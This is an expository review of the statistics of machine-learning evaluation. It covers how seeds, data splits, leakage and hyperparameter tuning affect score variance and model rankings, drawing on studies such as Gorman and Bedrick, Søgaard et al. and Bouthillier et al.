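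Summers and Dinneen's results make the order of the smaller sources in the 2021 ranking much less informative. If varying either the initial weights or the data order alone produces the full variation, then V_A and V_B in the equation for V are close to zero and almost all the variation is interaction. Hardly any initial weights are good across data orders, and hardly any data orders are good across initial weights. Earlier papers disagreed about whether initialisation or data order matters more, and for long training runs the question may have no useful answer. Sensitivity to small changes also helps explain why redrawing the data ranked first. A new training set changes the course of training even if the initial weights stay the same, so redrawing the data should produce about as much variation as a new seed, plus whatever the new test set adds.

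Jordan's results explain the size of that gap. On CIFAR-10, changing the seed caused about 40% as much variance as the binomial model predicts for a new test set. That fits the 2021 finding that the initial weights generally caused less than half as much variance as the data. The ranking therefore describes noise in measured scores and reveals little about how much each source changes a model's expected risk.

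When two methods are compared on 10,000 images and each score has a standard deviation of 0.149 points, the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 0.21 points. Jordan argued that researchers can safely train each configuration once if all runs are equally good. That is reasonable advice for choosing a model to use, but it doesn't remove this noise from a comparison of methods.

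Jordan also found cases where seeds do change model quality. Networks trained for only four epochs had a standard deviation of 0.52 points in expected risk. ResNets trained on ImageNet photographs varied by 0.034 points on new photographs of the same kind, but by 0.257 on sketches. The largest differences came from fine-tuning BERT-Large to recognise paraphrases, where the standard deviation was 2.08 points, against 0.21 for the smaller BERT-Base.

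### Does the order hold for language models?

Initialisation and data order seem to contribute about equally to the variation. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports five training runs of 300-million-parameter language models under each condition. The final loss had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied and 0.0082 when both did. Taken at face value, these figures imply that the interaction between the two accounts for about 63% of the total variance, but five runs give only a rough estimate of each standard deviation. For fine-tuning, *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites Dodge and colleagues' finding that the two sources had comparable effects in 2,100 BERT runs, but cautions against assuming the same of large-scale instruction tuning without checking.

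Numerical noise can matter as much as the seed. *AQLoRA* (2026) fine-tuned the language model phi-1.5 with a version of LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. Three runs with the same seed had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, and six runs with different seeds had 0.25. Fixing the seed would therefore not have removed the variation shown by that experiment's error bars. *LODESTAR* (2026) suggests that the seed matters more. Repeating a short reinforcement-learning run with the same seed moved its score by 0.0010, while the standard deviation across three training-data seeds was 0.0054. But the run was repeated only once, and two runs would land that close together about one time in ten even if numerical noise were as large as the seed effect.

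Whether the data still matters more than training noise depends on the task. It mattered much more in *Textual Planning with Explicit Latent Transitions* (2026), in line with the 2021 order. Two seeds gave the same held-out problems, and their scores differed by 1.5 points. With a third seed, the held-out problems were different and the score moved by 11 points. Such a large effect is unsurprising, since each domain had only five to ten problems and a fifth of them were used for testing.

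*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) comes closer to the experiment missing from the 2021 study, because it drew new pretraining data while keeping the test suite fixed. Across six combinations of data source, model size and selection method, the standard deviation of the score over three draws was at most 0.56 points, about the same as for new training seeds.

In some fine-tuning experiments the order reversed, and the seed moved the score more than the sampling of test items did. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* used LoRA and varied only the seed for the added weights and the data order. The variation between runs was roughly twice the sampling error from its 1,000 test items. Zhou and colleagues found a variance of 18.22 between seeds on RTE, a standard deviation of about 4.3 points. On 250 items, the binomial standard deviation cannot exceed 3.2 points at any accuracy,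 so some of their runs probably produced worse models. They used RoBERTa-large, which is similar to the BERT-Large model that was unstable in Jordan's experiments. On QQP, a task with much more data, the variance was only 0.07.

Large training noise can look like a real effect. *HALDETECT at ImageEval 2026 Shared Tasks* (2026) describes a 7-billion-parameter model whose error score on 1,000 test items fell from 0.049 to 0.035 as the fine-tuning set grew. All of those runs used seed 42. With three new seeds, the average score was about 0.040 at every fine-tuning set size. One of the original changes between sizes had looked statistically significant because its confidence interval excluded zero, but that interval accounted only for the choice of test items, not for training variation.

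Reinforcement learning adds another kind of data sampling, because agents learn from attempts that they or earlier models have made. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) trained agents in three settings, using three independent batches of such attempts and eight seeds per batch. The seed alone explained at most 10% of the variance in any setting. The batch explained 16–22% in the two easier settings and 48% in the hardest, though three batches are too few to estimate this well. In the easier settings, most of the variance was residual, which includes the interaction between seed and batch. This would be expected if training is highly sensitive and no seed is good regardless of the batch.

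Scores may vary less between seeds for larger models. In *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), reinforcement learning on programming problems gave a spread of roughly 0.7–1.0 points over three seeds for a 7-billion-parameter model and about 0.5 points or less for a 32-billion-parameter one. Pretraining can still produce large variation at moderate sizes: *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports large differences in benchmark accuracy between 1.3-billion-parameter models that differed only in their initial weights. Such measurements are rare for the largest models because they cost too much. *Signal and Noise* (2025) instead uses the variation between the last few saved versions of a model from one training run. This is much cheaper, but those versions all share the same initial weights and training path.

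In a 2021 study by Bouthillier and colleagues, tuning appeared to cause no more variation than initialisation. This was because they measured the variation that remained after a search had chosen the best settings. At least one large experiment supports their result. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) compared algorithms that train agents for control tasks. Among the best quarter of settings, hyperparameters and the seed caused comparable variation. Across all the settings tried, hyperparameters caused more variation than the seed in 92% of the combinations of algorithm and dataset. A researcher who tunes carelessly, or not at all, is exposed to this larger variation.

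The pretraining seed, which the 2021 study held fixed, can affect scores more than all the variation from fine-tuning. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (2026) analysed 98 fine-tuning runs that started from models with seven different pretraining seeds. The pretraining seed explained 89.9% of the variance in how well the fine-tuned models generalised. The paper also combined ten sets of initial weights with ten data orders, for 100 pretrained models. The best seed's initial weights did poorly on average with other data orders, and its data order did poorly with other weights. Each combination had only one pretraining run, so part of this result may be run-to-run noise. If the 89.9% is typical, comparing fine-tuning methods on a single pretrained model leaves the largest source of variation untested, however many fine-tuning seeds are used.

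## Should a benchmark keep one official split or draw random ones?

If scores change more with a new split of the data than with a new random seed, a ranking on an official split may partly reflect which examples happened to be in the test set. Gorman and Bedrick (2019), in *We need to talk about standard splits*, checked this for part-of-speech taggers, which label each word in a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on. Researchers had long compared English taggers on the Penn Treebank, a hand-labelled collection of Wall Street Journal articles. The official split, which dates from 2002, uses sections 0–18 for training, 19–21 for validation and 22–24 for testing.

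### Six taggers and twenty random splits

Gorman and Bedrick tried to rerun nine taggers, each claimed to be the most accurate of its time. Three failed to compile or run. The other six ranked in their published order on the official split: TnT (96.46% of words correct), Collins (97.14%), LAPOS (97.22%), Stanford (97.35%), NLP4J (97.42%) and Flair (97.74%).

To compare two taggers, they used McNemar's test, which considers only the words that one tagger got right and the other got wrong. If the taggers are equally good, each of these words is like the toss of a fair coin. Suppose Stanford alone is right on 1,000 words and LAPOS alone on 900. In 1,900 fair tosses, we expect 950 heads, with a standard deviation of √1900/2, or about 21.8. A count of 1,000 is 2.3 standard deviations above that, and a result at least this lopsided in either direction would happen about 2% of the time, which is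 below the usual 5% threshold for significance. On the official split, every pair of taggers differed significantly.

Gorman and Bedrick then drew twenty random splits, with 80% of the sentences for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing, and retrained every tagger on each. Each additional test adds another chance of a false alarm, so the Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, here 0.05/20 = 0.0025. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or less, even when the tests are related, as they are when splits share sentences. In the example above, Stanford's lead of 100 words would no longer be enough, because it would need a lead of about 132.

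They also repeated the experiment on part of OntoNotes, which contains many of the same articles with new labels. For each pair of taggers, the table shows the number of random splits, out of twenty, in which the second tagger was significantly more accurate than the first.

| Pair | Penn Treebank | OntoNotes |
|---|---|---|
| TnT, Collins | 20 | 20 |
| Collins, LAPOS | 20 | 7 |
| LAPOS, Stanford | 1 | 0 |
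| Stanford, NLP4J | 19 | 20 |
| NLP4J, Flair | 20 | 20 |

The taggers' ranking held on the random splits except for Stanford's lead over LAPOS, which was significant on the official Treebank split but on only one of the 20 random ones. On OntoNotes, the lead was never significant, and LAPOS scored higher in 14 of the 20 splits. Gorman and Bedrick concluded that the Stanford tagger was "overfit to the standard split" and not a genuine improvement.

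Their results don't quite establish that. The difference in scores had to meet a significance threshold of 0.05 on the official split but 0.0025 on each random split, so a small but real advantage could pass the first test and usually fail the second. LAPOS scored higher in only two of the twenty Treebank splits, which suggests that Stanford had a slight edge on that corpus, although the splits overlap and so don't provide independent evidence. The edge disappeared on OntoNotes, where a single annotator had labelled all the text and most of the repetitive financial news was missing. Stanford's advantage may therefore have depended more on the labels or the selection of sentences than on the split.

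Counting wins over splits can also rank models differently from averaging their scores. In a language experiment by Eve and colleagues, single splits ranked the model XLM-RoBERTa above BERT in roughly 70–85% of runs. But XLM-RoBERTa sometimes failed to learn, which lowered its average score. Averaging over 20 splits recovered the ranking by true average score in 56% of runs, compared with 24% for a single split. A larger test set did not help, because it cannot show that a model would have failed on other training data. Someone who can spot and restart a failed run may still prefer the model that usually wins.

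### What happens on new text?

Søgaard, Ebert and colleagues (2020), in *We Need to Talk About Random Splits*, objected that random splits only test a method on more of the same corpus, while its users will apply it to new text. They compared five kinds of test data on seven language tasks:

- the official split, where there was one;
- random splits;
- length-based splits, which put the longest sentences (about 10% of the data) in the test set;
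- adversarial splits, which make the test set as different as possible from the training set;
- new samples from similar sources, such as Xinhua news for a tagger trained on the Wall Street Journal.

Finding the test set that differs most from the training data would take too long, so the algorithm approximated it by picking a random example and putting its nearest neighbours in the test set. This left the model little similar text to learn from.

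Since some test sets are harder than others even for a guesser, they measured how much of a simple baseline's error each model removed:

r = (p_s − p_b) / (1 − p_b)

Here p_s is the model's score and p_b the baseline's. A model with 90% accuracy on a task where guessing gives 50% has an error reduction of 0.8.

The largest drop came on a task that uses BERT's representation of a sentence to detect whether two neighbouring words have been swapped. The error reduction was 0.81 on random splits, 0.71 on adversarial ones and 0.45 on sentences from other books. If half the sentences contain a swap, accuracy fell from about 90% on random splits to about 73% on other books.

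Random splits overestimated performance on new data in all seven tasks, length-based splits in five and adversarial splits in four. The mean squared difference from the result on new data was 0.030 for random splits, 0.015 for length-based splits and 0.011 for adversarial splits, but more than half of the figure for random splits comes from a single task, word-swap. Adversarial splits can also be much too pessimistic. In emoji prediction, the model did slightly worse than guessing on them (−0.04) but better than guessing on new tweets (0.09).

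There is less evidence that random splits give misleading rankings. Søgaard and colleagues compared their tagger with a version without its final layer, a conditional random field (CRF) that chooses all the labels in a sentence together. The full tagger scored higher on random splits (0.962 to 0.952) but lower on the Xinhua text (0.927 to 0.930). They report that the Xinhua difference is significant, but it is only 0.003 and comes from one pair of taggers on one new source.

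Some of the losses came from changes over time. Søgaard and colleagues trained three headline-writing models on similar amounts of news and tested them on articles from 2004. The model trained on 1999–2003 scored 0.208 on ROUGE-2, and one trained on a random half of 1994–2003 scored 0.205. The model trained on 1994–1998 scored 0.161, while copying the article's first sentence scored 0.110. Using training data that was five years older therefore removed about half of the model's advantage over copying. One small reason was that the spelling "US" had become more common than "U.S."

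### Two different questions

Gorman and Bedrick asked whether a difference between two methods would survive another draw from the same population. Søgaard and colleagues asked whether it would survive a change of population. Let d be the difference between the methods' scores on one split, Δ_same their true difference on data like the corpus, and Δ_new their true difference on the data that users will have. Then

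d − Δ_new = (d − Δ_same) + (Δ_same − Δ_new)

Averaging over random splits reduces the first bracket, as far as one dataset allows, but does not change the second. A new test set addresses the second, though a single one adds its own sampling noise.

Gorman and Bedrick's approach therefore works if the corpus represents the text the claim is about, and if the sentences are interchangeable enough for a random split to approximate a fresh sample. A Bayesian comparison Szymański and Gorman later proposed depends on a similar condition. Søgaard and colleagues' approach requires new samples that represent the text users will encounter. They checked that the Xinhua text was not wildly different from the Treebank. A simple classifier could tell it from the Treebank's validation section with 69% accuracy, compared with 64% for the Treebank's own test section. But a general claim about rankings would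 need several new sources and more than one pair of models.

In *The Effect of Data Partitioning Strategy on Model Generalizability*, Liu and Dorr (2024) compared random and adversarial splits of the same data. They tested four models that divide words into meaningful parts, such as "avocados" into "avocado" and "s", in 19 languages. For each language, they set aside 10–50% of the words to stand in for new data, then split the rest into training and evaluation sets.

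Random and adversarial splits each did better at predicting scores on the kind of data they imitate. When the words set aside were a random sample, random splits predicted the models' scores on them almost perfectly. For one small model, the average score was 0.68 on both the evaluation set and the words set aside. Adversarial splits predicted 0.59 for the same model, which then scored 0.67. The design nearly guaranteed this result, because a random split imitates a random sample. When Liu and Dorr instead chose the words set aside adversarially, predicted and actual scores differed by an average of 0.15 for random splits and 0.09 for adversarial ones.

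Random splits predicted rankings slightly better than adversarial ones, whether or not the words set aside were adversarial. When they were not, the ranking on the evaluation set matched the ranking on the words set aside in 91.47% of cases with random splits and 90.26% with adversarial splits. When they were, the figures were 78.67% and 75.79%. This was a weak test of close comparisons, because the best model usually led by about 0.12 and Liu and Dorr counted the two most common rankings as the same. They also warn against applying the result to other tasks.

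An adversarial split can become an official one. *BenchMake* (Barnard, 2025) describes a tool that finds extreme profiles in a dataset and puts the real examples closest to them in the test set. The tool always chooses the same examples, so other researchers can reproduce the split. A score on such a split shows how well a method handles unusual cases that were rare in training. It does not estimate the average error on new data or how much the score would change with another split.

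### How random splits leak information

Gorman and Bedrick found that the taggers they tested scored slightly higher on random splits than on the official one, and they attributed the difference to splitting by sentence. In the official split, "asbestos" occurs fifteen times in a single training article and only once in the test set. A random split would scatter that article's sentences across the training and test sets, so a tagger could learn the word from some of them and be tested on it in others. It would not have that advantage on a new article.

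This is an example of leakage, in which training gives a model information about the test examples that it would not have in real use. Random splits cause leakage when the data contains groups of similar examples, such as sentences from one document, images of one patient or measurements from neighbouring days.

Putting images of the same patient in both the training and test sets can inflate scores. In *Duplicate- and Patient-Overlap Leakage in Brain MRI Tumor Classification*, Li and Oluwadare (2026) trained four networks on 3,064 images from 233 patients, using two kinds of five-fold cross-validation. One kept all of a patient's images in the same fold. The other ignored patients but matched the first in fold sizes and numbers of each tumour type. Ignoring patients raised balanced accuracy, the average accuracy over the tumour types, by 3.2–4.6 points. For ResNet50, it rose from 93.9% to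 98.2%. The networks' confidence also appeared to match their accuracy much more closely, which could mislead a hospital about how far to trust them.

Other measurements range from a slight effect to a very large one:

- In lung cancer images, *Tumor-area mitosis proportion as an image-derived mitotic phenotype* reports an AUC (a ranking score where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect) of 0.92 when patients could overlap and 0.89 when they could not. Only 14% of the patients had been in both the training and test sets.
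- *EMFE* (2026), on malaria detection, cites two studies of blood cell images. Keeping patients separate lowered accuracy from 98.61% to 95.90% in one and from 96.90% to 78.00% in the other.
- *Auditing Data Leakage in Whole-Slide Image Multimodal Benchmarks* (2026) cites inflation of up to 41 points when small tiles cut from one patient's tissue image fell on both sides of the split.
- *Eye-Specific Supervision and Fellow-Eye Leakage Audit for Multi-Disease Binocular Fundus Recognition* (2026) cites inflation of 29% to 55% in detecting brain diseases from MRI slices, and points out that a patient's two eyes can cause the same problem.

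The effect is probably largest when a patient's images are nearly identical and all have the same label, because a network can then do well by recognising the patient. To isolate this cause, Li and Oluwadare kept the test images fixed and replaced some training images either with other images of the test patients or with images of the same tumour type from other patients. Only one of their five planned tests remained significant after correction. Random splits clearly gave higher scores on this dataset, but it remains uncertain how much of the increase came from recognising patients.

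Leakage affects a ranking only if some methods benefit from it more than others. Li and Oluwadare found that DenseNet121 was best when patients were kept apart and ResNet50 was best when they were not, but this reversal did not recur with new seeds. *Beyond IID* (2026), which introduces BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 tabular datasets, found larger changes. On two datasets with grouped examples, rankings from random splits had Kendall correlations of only 0.49 and 0.60 with those from grouped splits. Kendall's correlation is 1 when two rankings agree completely and −1 when one reverses the other. If there are no ties, about a quarter of the pairs of methods changed order on one dataset and a fifth on the other. The two datasets served as examples, so they don't show how often this happens.

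### Splitting by group, class or date

*Beyond IID* uses an example to show that the right split depends on the application as well as the data. Alice and Bob have the same records of card transactions. Alice looks for fraud among past transactions, so a random split gives her test data like the data she will work on. Bob wants to stop fraud as it happens, so he needs to train on earlier transactions and test on later ones. A random split would let his model train on transactions made after those it is tested on.

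A grouped split draws whole groups instead of single examples. Suppose a dataset has eight patients, A to H, with five images each. Patients A to D have a tumour and E to H do not. If a researcher draws 10 of the 40 images at random for testing, the chance that a given test image has none of the same patient's other images in the training set is

(9 × 8 × 7 × 6) / (39 × 38 × 37 × 36) ≈ 0.0015

So almost every test image has a close relative in the training set.

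For repeated grouped splitting, the researcher draws one patient from A to D and one from E to H, tests on all ten of their images and trains on the other thirty. The first test set might be patients B and G, and the next B and E. Drawing one patient from each class makes the split stratified. There are 16 possible test sets. Comparing scores across them shows how much the score depends on which patients are tested, but the dataset still has only eight patients. When groups differ in size or contain several classes, the researcher can only approximately balance the parts.

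The validation data used for tuning should follow the same rule. Otherwise tuning may favour settings that help the model recognise patients. *Beyond IID* found that, on data with groups or dates, grouped or time-ordered validation splits gave better test results on average than random ones, though the choice hardly changed the ranking of methods.

A benchmark can repeat a time-ordered split by moving the cut-off. A researcher might train on January to June and test on July, then train on January to July and test on August. BeyondArena uses several cut-offs, each with at least half the data before it. The spread of these scores reflects both chance and real change over time, since August may be harder to predict than July.

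In recommender systems, the choice of time-ordered split can change how models rank. A common split tests a system on each user's last action, so the training data may include actions that other users took later. A global time split uses one cut-off date for all users. *Time to Split* (2025) found that model rankings regularly changed between these two splits and with the choice of which later actions to predict, and were stable on only a few datasets. A dataset can also have both groups and dates, and splitting by one does not remove the influence of the other.

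### What is an official split good for?

An official split lets researchers compare a new result with old ones without rerunning every old method, which matters when retraining is expensive. Gorman and Bedrick needed a large computing grid to retrain Flair twenty times, and warned that many researchers could not afford it. BeyondArena, with up to 60 splits per dataset, cost about $50,000 to run. Using only the first split of each dataset would be nine times faster, and earlier work on a related benchmark found that this gives a similar ranking on average. Luck in individual splits partly cancels out over many datasets, so repeated splits are most useful for claims about a single dataset.

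Sometimes the official split contains a difference between training and test data that random splitting would erase. In *Evaluation Choices Shape Biomedical ML Claims*, Vangala, Peddi and colleagues (2026) studied a popular set of children's chest X-rays for detecting pneumonia. They trained a classifier on file properties alone, such as image dimensions and file size. It reached a balanced accuracy of 99.2% in cross-validation within the training images, but 49.6% on the official test images, no better than guessing. Healthy and sick children's images had evidently been stored or processed differently in the training set, and the pattern did not carry over to the test set.

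Pooling all of these images and splitting them again risks rewarding methods that exploit this shortcut. Published studies that did this reported accuracies of 93.7% and 98.8%, while a network that Vangala and colleagues tested on the official split reached 85.8%. The models also differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the split, but ranking the three results together would still be misleading.

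A fixed test set also lets a benchmark keep its test labels hidden. Repeated random splitting requires every label to be available for training, so none can be hidden. *NitiBench+* (2026), a benchmark of questions on Thai law, has three parts: an unpublished test set, a public validation set, and a reserve of 672 questions to replace the test set if it leaks. Its makers drew the test and validation sets to be alike, so a new model that does much better on the public questions than on the unpublished ones has probably trained on the public ones. Random splits of public data don't allow this check, because a language model may have seen all of the data during pretraining.

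Even when the test labels are hidden, researchers can submit many versions of a method and keep the best, so a benchmark may also need to limit submissions. Gorman and Bedrick suspected that years of selection on one public test set had favoured methods that suited its peculiarities. Such overfitting alone would make scores lower on random splits, but the taggers they tested scored slightly higher. However, random splits can place sentences from the same article in both the training and test sets, which raises scores, so the comparison cannot rule out overfitting.

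An official split can have the same faults as a careless random one. In *Scores That Hold, Benchmarks That Leak* (2026), Vangala, Guda and colleagues examined the most widely used collection of brain tumour images. Of the official test images, 28.8% had a near-duplicate in the training set. Among the test images they could trace to a patient, 95.5% came from patients who also had images in the training set. Removing the near-duplicates changed balanced accuracy by only about 0.9 points on average. This small change does not show the split was sound, because other images of the same patients remained in both the training and test sets.

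An official test set can also be an unlucky draw. Moutselos and Maglogiannis (2026), in *Reliable Benchmarking of Artifact Detection in Computational Pathology*, studied a benchmark for finding blur, ink and other defects in images of tissue slides. It has 24 test slides, but a few of them contain most of the marked defects. To account for this, they calculated the effective sample size,

n_eff = (Σ w_i)² / Σ w_i²

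where w_i is the area of marked defects on slide i. If every slide had the same area, n_eff would be 24, and if one slide had all of it, n_eff would be 1. The official test set had an effective size of 3.88. Among 200 random partitions of the same slides the median was 5.35, and only about 7% of the partitions were as uneven as the official one.

With so little information in the test set, it is hard to tell which of two methods is better. The original study reported that a new detector beat an older one, GrandQC, by 0.784 to 0.762 on the F1 score, which combines missed defects and false alarms. When Moutselos and Maglogiannis rebuilt the new detector from its published description, GrandQC led by 0.755 to 0.688. The 95% interval for GrandQC's lead ran from −0.068 to 0.213, so they could not tell which was better. They did not retrain the methods on the other partitions, so their survey,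 which took only minutes of computing, shows how unusual the official test set was but not how the ranking would have changed.

*A Multi-Probe Audit of Clinical-Interview Depression Detection Benchmarks* (2026) ranked 96 configurations by cross-validation and by official test set performance on a small benchmark for detecting depression from interviews. The best configuration in cross-validation came 20th on the official test set, and the winner on the official test set came 41st in cross-validation. When the researchers resampled the test subjects, the official winner came first only 32.3% of the time. Part of the disagreement may come from a real difference between the training and test subjects, so the cross-validation ranking is not necessarily the right one.

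A benchmark can keep most of the advantages of both by publishing an official list of many splits. Its makers can check once that the splits handle groups and dates correctly, and everyone can then compare methods on the same splits. BeyondArena already stores the train-test splits with each dataset, along with the columns that identify groups or times. If the benchmark also needs hidden labels, its makers can publish repeated splits of the public data and hold back a separate test set, preferably from a new source, for a final check.

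## Why is it not enough to repeat training with new seeds?

Suppose a researcher has enough compute for 100 training runs to measure how well a pipeline performs. Researchers usually train on the official split every time with a new seed and average the scores. If the researcher also drew a new random split for each run, the scores would vary more, because more things change between runs, but their average would usually be more reliable. Bouthillier and colleagues called this result counter-intuitive, and it underlies their first recommendation, to randomise as many sources of variation as possible.

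Suppose each score is the pipeline's true average plus two independent random errors, one from the split and one from training, each with a standard deviation of 1 point. If 100 runs with different seeds all use one split, they share the same split error. Averaging them cuts the variance of the training error from 1 to 0.01 but leaves the variance of the split error at 1, so the average has a variance of 1.01 and a standard deviation of about 1 point. If every run also gets a new split, both errors average out, and the variance falls to 0.02 and the standard deviation to 0.14 points.

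The researcher who keeps one split cannot see the problem in the scores. The scores have a standard deviation of about 1 point, which suggests that the average of 100 is accurate to about 0.1 points. The real uncertainty is ten times that. With a new split for each run, the scores have a larger standard deviation, 1.41 points, and dividing it by √100 correctly gives an uncertainty of about 0.14 points. This example treats each split as a fresh sample of data, but real splits all come from one dataset, which limits how much new splits reduce the uncertainty.

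### The variance of an average

The same reasoning works for any number of runs. Let one run's score have variance V, and let any two runs have correlation ρ. The variance of the sum of k scores is the sum of their k variances plus a covariance of ρV for each of the k(k − 1) ordered pairs. Dividing by k² gives the variance of the average:

V/k + ((k − 1)/k) × ρV

The V/k part shrinks towards zero as the researcher adds runs, while the rest grows towards ρV. Eve and colleagues use the same formula, taken from a 2003 paper by Nadeau and Bengio.

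Independent runs would give a variance of V/k, so k correlated runs are worth

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. At ρ = 0.5, 100 runs are worth 100/50.5, or about 2. At ρ = 0.1, they are worth 100/10.9, or about 9. The value can never exceed 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.5 even a million runs are worth no more than two independent ones.

### Where the correlation comes from

Runs are correlated because they have something in common. Let F stand for everything that stays the same from run to run, such as the split and the tuned hyperparameters, and let s be the score. The law of total variance divides the variance of s into two parts:

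V = Var(E(s | F)) + E(Var(s | F))

Here E(s | F) is the average score for one choice of F, taken over everything that still varies. V_shared is the variance of that average across choices of F, so it measures how much the choice of F matters. V_own is the variance among runs with the same F, averaged over choices of F.

Two runs with the same F and independent luck otherwise have only E(s | F) in common. Their covariance is therefore V_shared, and

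ρ = V_shared / V

With this value of ρ, the variance of the average simplifies to V_shared + V_own/k. In the invented example, V_shared and V_own are both 1, so ρ is 0.5. More runs reduce only V_own/k. To reduce V_shared, the researcher has to vary something that was fixed.

Keeping some factors fixed adds little error, because only the average effect of F counts. Summers and Dinneen, as well as Jordan, found that hardly any initial weights or data orders are good in general for image networks trained for long enough, so using one data order for every run adds almost nothing to V_shared. But a test set with unusually many hard examples lowers nearly every model's score, so if every run uses it, the average score will be too low as well.

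Bouthillier and colleagues (2021) write the variance of the average as conditional on the fixed factors, F, which would normally mean the variance for one choice of F. But for one choice the runs are independent, so their correlation, ρ, would be zero. The correlation appears only across the choices a researcher might have made. The paper's formula for the mean squared error then adds the squared bias for one choice of F. V_shared already measures this error, so the formula counts it twice unless the bias term means only the bias left after averaging over all the choices.

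### Two estimators and their costs

Varying the tuning takes the most compute, because each new search trains the model many times. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore compared two ways of estimating a pipeline's average score from k runs, when each search tries T settings.

The ideal estimator repeats the whole pipeline k times and averages the scores. Each repetition has three steps:

1. Draw new seeds and a new random split.
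2. Search for good hyperparameters with T trials, using only the training and validation data.
3. Train a model with the best settings and score it on the test data.

The fixed-tuning estimator, which the paper calls the biased estimator, runs the search once, on one random split. It then reuses those settings k times, each time with new seeds, a new split or both, and averages the k scores.

For k runs with T trials per search, the ideal estimator needs on the order of kT trainings, and the fixed-tuning estimator needs on the order of k + T. If k and T are both 100, that is about 10,000 trainings compared with 200. In the 2021 experiments, 100 runs took 1,070 hours with the ideal estimator and 21 hours with the fixed-tuning one.

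The runs of the ideal estimator share only the dataset. Their mean estimates the average over divisions of that dataset with variance V/k, which falls to zero as k grows. For a claim about new data, the dataset also belongs to F, so the error it contributes remains however large k is.

### How much did varying more things help?

Bouthillier and colleagues tested three versions of the fixed-tuning estimator on the same five tasks. One varied only the initial weights, one only the data split, and one everything except the tuning. They repeated each version 20 times, with new random choices for whatever stayed fixed, and measured how much the averages differed.

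| What changed between runs | Number of ideal runs that 100 runs were worth |
|---|---|
| Initial weights | about 2 at most |
| Data split | 2 to 10, depending on the task |
| Everything except tuning | 2 to 100, depending on the task |

All three versions require the same amount of compute. Varying only the initial weights worked best on RTE, the small text-entailment task, where 100 runs gave about as precise an estimate as two ideal runs. According to the formula, the sources that stayed fixed accounted for about half of the variance on RTE and more than half on the other tasks.

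Varying everything except tuning matched the ideal estimator only on the protein-binding task, which the researchers suspected was because tuning caused relatively little variation there. On the other four tasks, precision stopped improving before it reached that of the ideal estimator. On at least one of them, 100 runs gave only about as much precision as two runs of the ideal estimator, so randomising everything else could not make up for having tuned only once.

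On the protein-binding task, varying the data alone gave an estimate at most as good as one from about ten ideal runs. Keeping the training seeds fixed therefore made the estimate meaningfully worse on that task, though Jordan's results would suggest otherwise for image networks. This is a reason to vary the seeds as well as the split, since doing so takes no extra training.

These equivalents are rough, because a variance calculated from 20 repetitions is uncertain by about a third. A version that appears equivalent to two ideal runs might be equivalent to one and a half or three. The ordering is more reliable, because on every task, varying more sources either reduced the spread of the averages or left it about the same.

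The researchers also separated each version's bias from its variance. On every task, the bias was about the same for all three versions, but the correlation between runs dropped sharply as more sources varied, so the improvement came from the lower correlation. They compared this effect to bagging, a method that combines the predictions of models trained on different random samples of the data so that their errors partly cancel.

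### Twenty fits on one split or on twenty

The 2021 experiments compared different amounts of randomisation within one dataset. Eve and colleagues drew 1,000 new datasets from a simulated regression task, so they could also measure the error on new data. For each dataset, they trained every method 20 times on one fixed split, changing only the random state, and 20 times on reshuffled splits. Each model was trained on 100 examples, and the test set was a fifth of the dataset.

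From each score they subtracted the model's error on a very large independent sample, which removed the real differences in quality between models and left the test-set noise. They then divided this noise into a shared part and a fit-specific part. The shared part is the error that all fits on a given split have in common because of which examples happen to be in the test set. The fit-specific part arises because different fits do badly on different test examples. These parts correspond to V_shared and V_own when F is the split, so averaging 20 fits on a frozen split divides the fit-specific part by 20 and leaves the shared part unchanged.

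The table shows how much of the noise was specific to individual fits, and how many times smaller the standard deviation of the 20-fit average was when the splits were reshuffled than when one split was reused.

| Method | Fit-specific share of the noise | Reduction from reshuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Ridge regression | 0% | 1.9 times |
| ExtraTrees | 1% | 1.9 times |
| Small neural network | 55% | 1.7 times |
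| Random features | 65% | 2.0 times |

Ridge regression, a linear regression that penalises large coefficients, involves no randomness, so its 20 fits on a fixed split are identical and 19 of them add no information. ExtraTrees averages 200 randomised decision trees in each fit, which cancels nearly all of the randomness. The random-features method fits a ridge regression to 50 randomly generated transformations of the inputs, so its fits differ much more.

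For random features, the formula predicts that 20 fits on a frozen split are equivalent to 20/(1 + 19 × 0.35), or about 2.6, independent fits. The measured value was 2.3, meaning that a single fit would have needed a test set 2.3 times as large to match the 20 fits. With 20 fits on reshuffled splits, the figure was 9.3, so new seeds helped this method, but much less than new splits did.

Twenty fully independent scores would have reduced the standard deviation for ridge regression by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. Reshuffling achieved less than half of that because all 20 splits came from the same 125 examples. This comparison also covers only test-set noise on small simulated datasets. On ordinary scores, new seeds also average out some of the real differences in quality between models, and new splits also average out the effect of training on one particular set of examples.

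New seeds help more when training is less stable. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, training moved the score about twice as much as the choice of test items did, so it contributed about four times the variance. At most about a fifth of the combined variance could then have been common to all the runs, so averaging many seeds on that fixed test set would reduce the variance at least as much as averaging about five independent runs. The error from the choice of test items would remain.

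Varying the split along with the seed takes no more training runs than varying the seed alone. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that setting no seeds is the simplest way to randomise everything, but they recommend giving each source of randomness a new seed for every run. The split should still keep data from the same patient, document or date together where necessary.

### What does a single tuning run leave behind?

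When the split and the training seeds vary, the main thing the runs still share is the tuned settings. If the search happened to find unusually good settings, every run benefits and the average is too high, while an unlucky search makes it too low. For a given set of settings, this error is a bias, so more runs with those settings cannot reduce it.

The formula suggests a compromise between one search and a search for every run. Suppose a researcher runs c separate searches and divides k runs equally among them. The variance of the average is then

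V_shared/c + V_own/k

and the cost is about cT + k trainings. Take a case where V = 1, the tuned settings account for 10% of the variance, and both k and T are 100. One search gives a variance of 0.109 for about 200 trainings. Five searches give 0.029, worth about 34 ideal runs, for about 600 trainings. The ideal estimator gives 0.01 for about 10,000. Most of the benefit comes from the first few extra searches.

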